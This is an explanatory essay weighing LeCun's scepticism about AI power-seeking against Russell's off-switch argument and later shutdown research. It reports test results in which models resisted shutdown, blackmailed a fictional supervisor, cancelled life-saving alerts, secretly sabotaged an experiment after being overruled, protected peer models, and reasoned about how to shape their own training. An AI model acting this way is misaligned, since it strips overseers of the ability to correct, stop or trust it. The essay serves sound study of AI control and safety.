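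There may also be little warning before human-level AI arrives. LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, and that getting from there to human intelligence is easier. If he is right, human-level AI could come soon after the first machine that deals with the world as well as a dog does, and people who waited for that machine before starting on safety would have very little time.

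ThePrint reports that LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build a world model that is both more powerful and more controllable than an LLM. So even if LLMs are a dead end, as he argues, it doesn't follow that AI will stay weak. The stronger his case against LLMs, the more investors and researchers should move to the approach he expects to succeed. He can argue that his design will make the new systems safe, but that is a separate question from how far away they are.

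### What other researchers expect

LeCun's view of LLMs is common among researchers. *Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a survey answered by 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of things people can. The survey predates the results of 2026 and does not show how many respondents expected some other approach to succeed soon.

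Someone can agree with LeCun about LLMs and still worry about AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. However, the sample was small, and unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's lack of concern, because he has argued about those ideas for years.

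*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which took place in October 2023. It received 2,778 replies from people who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of about 15%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was 13 years earlier than the forecast from the previous year's survey. But when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so researchers evidently do not have firm opinions about the timing.

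The answers about catastrophe also depended on the wording:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |

The last figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but these numbers are not measurements. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. A similar survey in 2022, with 738 replies and a response rate of 17%, produced the same medians of 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction from loss of control.

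The surveys show that LeCun's near-certainty is unusual among AI researchers. Most of those who answered in 2023 thought, as he does, that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This does not establish that LeCun is wrong, because researchers who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects.

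Hinton and LeCun set out their disagreement again in October 2026, mostly without addressing each other. LeCun had told Forlini that he was not worried about extinction at all, and 박 reported him saying in Seoul that AI taking over the world was only science fiction. Hinton used the same phrase to argue the opposite, saying in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that agents escaping confinement and hacking a company "used to be the domain of science fiction". In Vienna, according to Krone's *KI-Pionier*, he divided people into deniers (who put the chance of extinction at zero), prophets of doom (who put it at 99%), and reasonable people like himself. He named nobody, but LeCun comes close to his description of a denier. Hinton added that his own figure also means we will probably be all right if we do the right things.

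According to Krone's headline, Hinton expects superintelligence in about ten years. LeCun thinks it will probably take longer, but his more optimistic dates are not far from Hinton's. Both expect machines to become smarter than people. They disagree more about what would happen next. LeCun compares the future machines to a politician's staff, who may be much smarter than the politician and still do as they are told.

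## Whether intelligent machines would seek power

In comparing AI systems to a politician's staff, LeCun assumes that a very clever subordinate need not want the politician's job. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defended this assumption in their 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it does not determine what the goal is. An animal's goals come from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped its ancestors to survive and breed. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals to gain rank and have more offspring. People therefore tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to have no survival instinct and no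 wish to rule.

Zador and LeCun take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. But the males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

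The animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but they can't show that only evolution produces self-preserving behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and nobody thinks it has an instinct. Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, gives this example in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, a Romanian article on models that resist shutdown. The vacuum cleaner's designers meant it to recharge itself, whereas safety researchers worry that a machine might protect itself without anyone intending it.

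### A reason to stay switched on

Their argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead an agent to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the standard definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that some things are worth having because they would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Money is a familiar example. A nun who wants to open a hospital and a gambler who wants to buy a racehorse both need money, even if neither values it for its own sake.

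When LeCun posted his article on Facebook in September 2019, a commenter, Elliot Olds, applied this idea to AI. He imagined an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown because it could earn nothing while off, and seek power because power would help it earn more. Russell, Bengio and others joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

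Russell reduced the argument to a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone may switch the machine off before it delivers the coffee, but the machine can press a button that stops that person. Russell said the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

He gave no numbers, but simple ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, nothing else has any value, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the machine off on the way. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, the expected value is 1. A machine that chooses the plan with the highest expected value will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no survival instinct or hostility to anyone.

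In this example, penalizing the machine for disabling the switch works only if the penalty is larger than the chance that someone will use the switch. With a penalty of 0.1 and a 5% chance, disabling the switch yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and leaving it alone yields 0.95, so the machine leaves it alone. If the chance rises to 20%, leaving it alone yields only 0.8, so the machine disables it.

| Chance of switch-off | Penalty for disabling | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | What the machine does |
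|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.95 | 1.00 | disables it |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | leaves it alone |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | disables it |

In general, the machine disables the switch whenever the chance of switch-off multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the penalty. A fixed penalty is therefore least reliable when the machine is doing something alarming, because that is when people are most likely to reach for the switch. A penalty that works for coffee may also fail for a more valuable task. If the task is worth 100, even a 5% chance of interruption lowers the expected value by 5, so a penalty of 0.1 makes almost no difference.

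An absolute ban on disabling the switch removes this problem, since no amount of coffee can outweigh it. But the ban has to cover every way of disabling the switch, including breaking it, talking the owner out of using it, and making sure the owner is never in the room. A designer who lists the forbidden actions will probably miss some. The designer could instead forbid anything that makes shutdown less likely, but that may rule out too much, since even closing the kitchen door could slow down someone on their way to the switch.

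### LeCun's five replies

LeCun told Russell that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world", where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives without safeguards. He gave five reasons why he thought people could keep control.

He first pointed out that the robot's reason to preserve itself ends with the task, so its owner can turn it off once it has brought the coffee. That is true of fetching coffee, but an order to make as much money as possible is never completed. A machine with a limited task can also do damage before it finishes, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

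LeCun next replied that the safeguards are obvious. Nobody would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding terms to prevent harm, he said, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot that would sacrifice a life to get coffee, though she called aligning machines with human values a research challenge. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, because the standard method in AI assumes that the designer knows the right objective and can fix it in advance. He gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many exceptions to write them all into an objective, and that companies were under pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough.

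The analogy with brakes makes the problem look easier than it is, because engineers know what brakes have to do and drivers can test them on an empty road. The penalty in the coffee example is meant to work like a brake, but it fails as soon as the odds change.

Later research suggests that safeguards are possible but can make a machine less useful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that meet certain conditions of rational choice and care about tampering with their shutdown button only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is off. A designer who rewards shutdown to prevent resistance may therefore create a machine that keeps shutting itself down.

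Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to avoid both outcomes by training agents to have no preference about how long they run. This worked almost perfectly in small computer games in which an agent collects coins. But Thorstad gives an example of a drawback. In a game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained by Cullen's method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it often misses a coin. In real work, too, there are often good reasons to keep going, and an assistant that stopped at random would not be much help.

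LeCun's third reply was that people can amend objectives. He said that a competent designer would include a way to add new terms when a machine misbehaved in unforeseen ways. He compared this to educating children and passing laws for adults and companies, and said that it would be easier with machines because people can modify their firmware. Bengio agreed that people have much more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. But he worried that more powerful agents are better at exploiting gaps in their objectives and do more harm by doing so, which leaves less time to react. Russell gave the example of fossil-fuel companies, which he said had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted everyone who tried to correct their behaviour.

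The coffee example also shows why a machine might resist correction. Reprogramming the robot to fetch tea instead would stop it from fetching coffee just as switching it off would, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has the same reason to prevent both. LeCun can therefore rely on amending a machine's goals only if the machine cannot interfere or has been built to accept the changes.

He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, because it has to obey the laws of physics, needs power and can be attacked. A virus, he noted, can kill a person far more intelligent than itself. Zador added that killing people would seldom be a robot's best plan, because it would risk retaliation. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He said an all-powerful robot could simply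 put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Zador gives a good reason to doubt that a machine would choose violence, but the same reasoning doesn't rule out covert resistance. A machine that would lose an open fight is better off avoiding one, which it could do by obeying or by hiding what it is doing. People could also physically attack a robot in a kitchen more effectively than software that can run on rented computers in several countries.

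LeCun's last reply was that an AI built only to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would beat it every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador had proposed something similar, robots that protect people from other robots, and Russell joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders might make things worse, since they would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun said they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

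LeCun's claim was more plausible in 2019, when the best programs at chess and Go were specialised, than it is now. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in late 2026 were general-purpose. A defensive AI would also have to notice the rogue AI in time and have as much computing power. LeCun suggested that if a machine became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, a similarly powerful machine could set them instead. Bengio replied that, in machine learning, networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that training a system against a judge that never changes does not work well.

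None of the five replies proves that people could keep control, but a machine would have to get past several defences at once, and each makes catastrophe less likely. Bengio thought the two sides really differed over how much risk to accept. To him, LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell did not want to take the remaining risk when human survival was at stake. LeCun suggested they all agreed that objectives have effects nobody can predict and that people must be able to change those objectives. He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a very powerful machine with a bad objective that they could not change.

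LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Otherwise, he said, orangutans would try to dominate each other, since power would be useful to them. The likely reason they don't is that they do not plan far enough ahead. In a machine that calculates, an intermediate goal is worth whatever it adds to the chance of reaching the final goal, so the drive toward it can be almost as strong as the drive toward the final goal.

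### How the answer depends on the machine's surroundings

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, read the exchange as it happened and later wrote a critical review of it. He agreed with Russell and Bengio more often than with LeCun and Zador, but he thought everyone involved was confused. In his view, they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, given a particular environment and what we believe about the objectives the machine might have.

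Russell's example depends on the details of its environment, which contains a switch, a person who might use it and a button that stops that person. If there is no chance of anyone using the switch, leaving it alone and disabling it are both worth 1, so even the smallest penalty for disabling it is enough to make the machine leave it alone. Russell therefore proved that a machine without built-in drives can have a reason to resist shutdown, but not that every machine will. LeCun and Zador made the opposite mistake. Turner pointed out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that a machine that never evolved will lack one. But he thought they were right to ask why an objective that people choose should reward seeking power at all.

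Turner and his colleagues proved theorems about when an agent would seek power, which they define, roughly, as the ability to achieve many different goals. They showed that in many environments, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open.

Suppose, for example, that a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the shutdown outcome has a one in four chance of being the best, so staying on is the best choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. Any goal that favours shutdown can also be turned into three that favour staying on, by swapping the value of the shutdown outcome with that of each of the others in turn. If staying on gave the machine 99 outcomes to choose from, 99% of goals would favour it.

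The same counting would favour shutdown in an environment where shutting down led to more outcomes than staying on. The theorems also assume that the machine finds the best possible plan and gives enough weight to the distant future. Counting goals does not show which goals a real AI system will have, because developers do not pick goals at random.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind tried to connect the theorems with training. They assumed that training determines how an AI system behaves in situations like those in its training, but that in other situations the system is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training. They then constructed a new situation in which avoiding shutdown would serve most of those goals. Thorstad, who doubts many arguments for existential risk, rejects the assumption. He says that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will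 probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. He is right that AI models apply what they have learned to new cases, so the goals that fit their training are not all equally likely. Turner now thinks that part of his own approach was also mistaken, because it treated the reward used in training as the goal that a system acquires, when rewards only strengthen some of the processes that led to them.

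Thorstad has a more general objection to instrumental convergence. Staying switched on may help a machine achieve one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Human extinction would also prevent it from achieving many goals it might have. Bostrom's thesis implies that a machine would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe only if its goals also give little weight to people, or much more weight to something else. The coffee machine is dangerous because coffee is its only goal. Safety researchers therefore need to show that real systems might end up with goals that leave out most of what people care about, or give it too little weight.

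### Machines that are unsure what people want

Thorstad thinks a machine could comply with a request to shut down even if it would rather keep running, because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and a machine that cares about the consequences should take that evidence seriously. Thorstad's dog does something similar when it picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to, even though it would like to eat it.

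Russell had already proposed a remedy based on this idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues at Berkeley. In their model, the off-switch game, a machine tries to do what a person wants but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that the person values the action at 1 and a 30% chance that they value it at −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops the machine when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The machine does best by leaving the person in control of the off switch, because the person, who was only an obstacle in the coffee example, now has information the machine needs.

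In the 2019 exchange, Bengio said he liked Russell's use of uncertainty. But the machine's incentive to wait for the person weakens as the machine becomes more confident or the person less reliable. Suppose the machine is 99% sure the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in 20. Acting at once is then worth 0.97 and waiting only about 0.94, so the machine goes ahead. That may be the right choice if its confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident machine will do the same. The game also assumes that the machine is trying to satisfy the person. A machine whose only goal was to get coffee would learn nothing useful from the person's objections.

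### What models have done in tests

During the exchange, LeCun objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said systems learned to meet an objective in training and then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not spontaneously deviate from it. By 2025, researchers could test AI agents that made plans and used tools.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

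The models had instructions to finish the problems and none to allow the shutdown, so their position was much like the coffee machine's. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work reduced resistance to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced it to 2%.

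Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained exactly how to allow the shutdown. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about conflicting instructions rather than an attempt to survive, which is closer to LeCun's view. But Russell never claimed that machines would have a drive to survive, and the first results fit his argument well. The models kept working on their task even when this undermined people's control over them, and they differed in what it took to stop them.

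Thorstad points out that this was one task, with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. The last point is true only of the runs in which the models were told to comply. Before the researchers added that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted almost every time.

Anthropic's tests in 2025 involved more serious misbehaviour. In the best-known one, a Claude model could learn from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Models from other companies did the same. Lawfare reports that in 65% of simulations of another scenario, an AI system in charge of emergency alerts cancelled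 alerts that would have saved a person's life. Lawfare takes these results as support for old warnings that AI systems which pursue goals strategically will by default use any strategy that might succeed.

The researchers designed these situations to put the models under pressure. Each model had a mission, an immediate threat to it and a convenient way to remove the threat, with few acceptable alternatives. The 96% result shows that a model which behaved well in conversation could do something very harmful when the circumstances favoured it. It does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

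A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in newer models (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). In one scenario, set in a fictional AI laboratory, a model had objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project leaders went ahead, and some models then interfered with the experiment without permission. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so secretly in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so secretly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, although many of them interfered and told the team.

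This is some evidence that models may act to defend a value against the people in charge, even when their own survival is not at stake. But Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their figures can't be used to rank one company's models against another's. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Gemini secretly interfered at a similar rate in the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a difference.

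Researchers at the University of California found that models also acted to protect other models from shutdown, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. This behavior, which they call peer preservation, was more common when a model knew that other models existed. They suggest it may reflect a general reluctance to harm other agents, or something like solidarity among AI systems. This is a problem for LeCun's proposal that one AI should police another, because an AI that is reluctant to shut others down would police them poorly.

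### Whether copied behaviour is safer

LeCun defended OpenAI's agents to Forlini by saying they had only done as they were asked. That defence would also apply to the laboratory tests, since the researchers gave the models goals and then put an obstacle in the way. But people give agents goals all the time, and obstacles are common in ordinary work, so Russell's problem would remain.

Another explanation, which also fits LeCun's view that machines have no drives of their own, is that the models were copying people. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive and machines that turn on their makers. Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica's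 *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model had most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* also describes patterns in the training data, together with a poor grasp of instructions, as a likelier cause than anything resembling a biological drive.

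Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI seeking survival and resources reveal more about us than about language models. If Anthropic is right, these stories have also become a small part of the problem they describe. That would give LeCun another reason to dislike them, but it would hardly be a reason to trust a model trained on them.

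In a 2026 note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, Bengio writes that nobody gives these systems the goal of surviving. He thinks they adopt it because surviving helps them achieve other goals, and that imitating human text may reinforce it.

Whether copied behaviour is safer depends partly on how consistent it is. A model playing a villain may drop the role when the situation changes, whereas one with a lasting goal that required it to stay running would keep looking for opportunities to do so. Imitation is safer in this respect, and the tests in which clearer instructions ended the resistance suggest that at least some of the behaviour is of this shallower kind. But while the role lasts, an AI agent that publishes someone's secrets does the same harm whether it is pursuing a goal or imitating a character in a novel. Imitation may also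 be harder to predict, because nobody knows every story a model has learned from or what will trigger it to imitate one.

Behaviour learned from text should at least be easier to change, and Anthropic has had considerable success changing it. It found that its earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, had not carried over well to agents that use tools. Training an earlier model on examples of good behaviour in situations that closely resembled the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

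That supports LeCun's belief that developers can correct bad behaviour once they find it, but a model can score zero on one test and still have the underlying tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic says its methods cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

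A report from October 2026 describes behaviour that neither prompting nor copying explains very well. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, was reviewing routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect its later training. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might make it misbehave more often in future. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

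GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so in these cases the reasoning may have done no harm. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged and pursue them later. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about how its work would be scored. If so, developers could not prevent it just by removing frightening stories from the training data. LeCun's reply that people can always amend a machine's objective would also be weaker, because training is the main way they do this with today's models.

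## LeCun's proposal for AI with built-in guardrails

LeCun calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and has proposed an alternative, objective-driven AI, in which a system chooses its actions by minimising explicit cost functions. He therefore disagrees with safety researchers about the source of the problem as well as its size. Many of them expect almost any very capable agent to be hard to control, while LeCun blames the way companies now build AI and expects a better design to remove most of the danger.

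LeCun complains that an LLM has no real objective. How it responds to a user's request depends entirely on its training, which he called "a very weak specification" in a July 2025 conversation recorded by Digital Watch. In a Paris lecture that February, quoted by Language Log, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with his reassurance in Seoul that developers can fine-tune an LLM not to give dangerous answers, unless he thinks fine-tuning is good enough for a chatbot but not for a machine that takes actions.

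LeCun promises much more from his own design. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that people can give such systems goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". He expects the systems to be equally unable to violate their guardrails, which are costs or constraints that rule out harmful actions whatever the task.

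### From a request to an action

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes the design in detail. He called it a position paper and said he was proposing a way to combine ideas that were almost all older. The machine has six parts, which are easiest to follow in an example. A household robot has to carry a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table while a small child plays on the kitchen floor. One guardrail is that the robot must keep hot things at least a metre away from people.

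The configurator prepares the other parts for the task. Here it would make "soup on the table" the goal and direct the perception module's attention to the pan, the floor and the child. The perception module estimates the kitchen's current state from the camera images. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the state of the kitchen after each one. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, so a high number means a bad state. A short-term memory stores the states and their numbers.

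The cost module has a fixed part and a part that learns. Guardrails belong in the fixed part, called the intrinsic cost, which designers write and the robot's learning cannot change. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an earlier outline of the design, lists damage to the robot and violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour among the things the intrinsic cost would penalise.

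The critic, the part that learns, is a neural network that predicts future intrinsic cost. To train it, the system retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost that followed from memory, then adjusts the critic so that its prediction is closer to that cost. With a trained critic, the system can detect that a situation is going badly without simulating everything that might happen next. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that culture, norms and other people influence the machine through the critic.

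The robot then chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum, over the predicted states s[1] to s[T], of (task cost + guardrail costs)

The world model supplies the predicted states, and each cost has a weight, which determines how much it counts.

Suppose the robot looks eight steps ahead. Each predicted state in which the soup is not on the table costs 1, and each one in which the pan is within a metre of the child costs another 10. The last column shows what happens if the guardrail's cost is only 2 instead of 10.

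| Plan | Cost of delay | Predicted states too close to the child | Total if each costs 10 | Total if each costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the kitchen | 3 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Round the table | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait at the stove | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With a guardrail cost of 10, the robot goes round the table. It carries out only the first movement or two, then looks again and makes a new plan, so it can react if the child crawls towards it. Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. The main difference is that LeCun's machine learns its model of the world, while a traditional controller gets one from an engineer.

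A real robot would have far more than three plans to consider. LeCun wants every part of the system to be differentiable, so that the robot can calculate how a small change in any movement would change the total cost and adjust the whole plan to lower it. He concedes that this may not work when the cost changes abruptly. The soup guardrail's cost jumps at one metre, so its designer would have to smooth out the jump or use a slower search method.

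LeCun wants to build the world model as a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns what the robot sees now into a list of numbers that represents the scene. Another encoder does the same for what the robot sees a moment later, and a third network learns to predict the later list from the earlier one. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel. In Meta AI's example, a driver has to anticipate what other cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. Training also has to keep the representations informative, because if an encoder produced the same numbers for every scene, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. An extra variable represents what can't be determined from the current scene, such as which way the child will turn, and changing it produces different possible futures.

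### Whether the guardrails would hold

In the last column of the table, the plan with the lowest total penalty is to carry hot soup past the child. The guardrail is working, but its penalty is one of several, and the penalty for delay outweighs it. Raising the guardrail's penalty to 10 helps only until the task becomes urgent enough to outweigh that too, as happened with the fixed penalties in the coffee example.

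In 2025 LeCun described guardrails as absolute, telling an interviewer that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". Such a system would reject any plan that broke a guardrail, however much time it saved, whereas the cost module in the 2022 paper adds all its terms together. Absolute limits fit his promise better, but they require a safe default for when every plan breaks a guardrail, and they work only if the machine can tell which plans break one.

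The weights are another weak point. The configurator changes them so that the robot can concentrate on different goals at different times, and it could turn off a guardrail by setting its weight to zero. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost might make the machine's basic drives hard to control, including the costs that serve as guardrails, and he preferred to let the configurator change only the weights. That restriction would still let it disable a guardrail. A designer could prevent this by permanently fixing the guardrails' weights and letting the configurator adjust only the others.

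The robot also doesn't always plan. Planning is slow, and the machine can plan for only one task at a time, so LeCun's design lets it turn practised skills into habits. A separate network learns to imitate the actions that planning produced, then selects actions directly from what the robot perceives, without using the world model or the cost module. A robot that practised carrying soup in an empty kitchen might acquire a habit that doesn't account for children. The designer could make it plan whenever someone is nearby, but then another part must detect the person in time and interrupt the habit.

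A guardrail also requires the system to detect what is forbidden. This is easy when a sensor measures it directly, as with several of the fixed costs LeCun suggests, such as those for excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. Those mostly protect the robot. To protect a child, the system has to infer where the child is from a learned representation, and no engineer can write that inference as a simple formula. JEPA may make this harder, because its encoder can drop information that is difficult to predict. That is useful for the movement of leaves, but small children's movements are also difficult to predict. Training also rewards the encoder for keeping information, so it will not necessarily drop the child's location, but the basic method does not give a child more weight than a leaf.

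Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, raised a related difficulty in the comments on his *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). The intrinsic cost is fixed, but the representations it takes as input keep changing as the machine learns. A pattern of numbers that meant "person near the pan" in March may mean something else by June. One commenter suggested that the world model should learn so slowly that it hardly changes between versions, perhaps over as long as five years. That would keep the guardrail accurate, but the robot would lose much of the ability to learn that LeCun wants it to have.

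Even a guardrail that always recognises the child applies only to the future that the world model predicts. If the model predicts that she will stay where she is and she crawls round the table, the plan that looked safest leads straight to her. A better model would allow for this, but the robot might still take the risk. A 5% chance that she gets in the way once adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the cost of the detour, bringing it to 6.5, which is still below the cost of 8 for waiting. The robot therefore takes the detour, with a 5% chance of bringing hot soup within a metre of her.

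*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, confirms that planners which minimise expected cost are vulnerable to rare disasters and to badly specified costs. Some planners work to a safety budget instead, but they may keep to it only on average if the network that estimates the danger is inaccurate. A stricter method, reachability planning, checks whether the machine can stay in safe states despite any disturbance up to a stated limit. For example, if the designer assumes that the child can move a metre a second in any direction, the robot rejects every plan in which she could reach the pan. This is much closer to a guarantee, though it fails if she moves faster than that.

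Searching harder for good plans makes such errors worse. Suppose a learned guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. A robot that compares three plans will rarely encounter such a mistake. If it examines 100,000 dangerous plans, about 100 will look safe, and the robot is likely to choose one of them because they are as fast as other dangerous shortcuts but the guardrail doesn't penalize them. This can happen when the robot simply picks the best-scoring plan, without any aim of evading the guardrail.

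In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio warned that critics are biased, and said that researchers who train a system with one therefore use it to make learning less noisy and do not treat its score as the objective. His warning applies to LeCun's planner, which minimises a total that includes the critic's predictions. Any bias in the critic therefore affects what the robot does.

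### Whether the fixed costs would give a machine good motives

Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to AI that people can control, but only if someone first works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, a hard problem that LeCun covered in a few phrases. LeCun suggests equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company, praise and joy.

Byrnes thinks hunger, pain and curiosity would work against human control. A robot that suffers as its battery runs down has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger, and a curious robot has a reason to avoid owners who might give it nothing interesting to do. Removing these drives would not be enough. A machine may need curiosity to learn, and instrumental convergence applies just as much to a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell.

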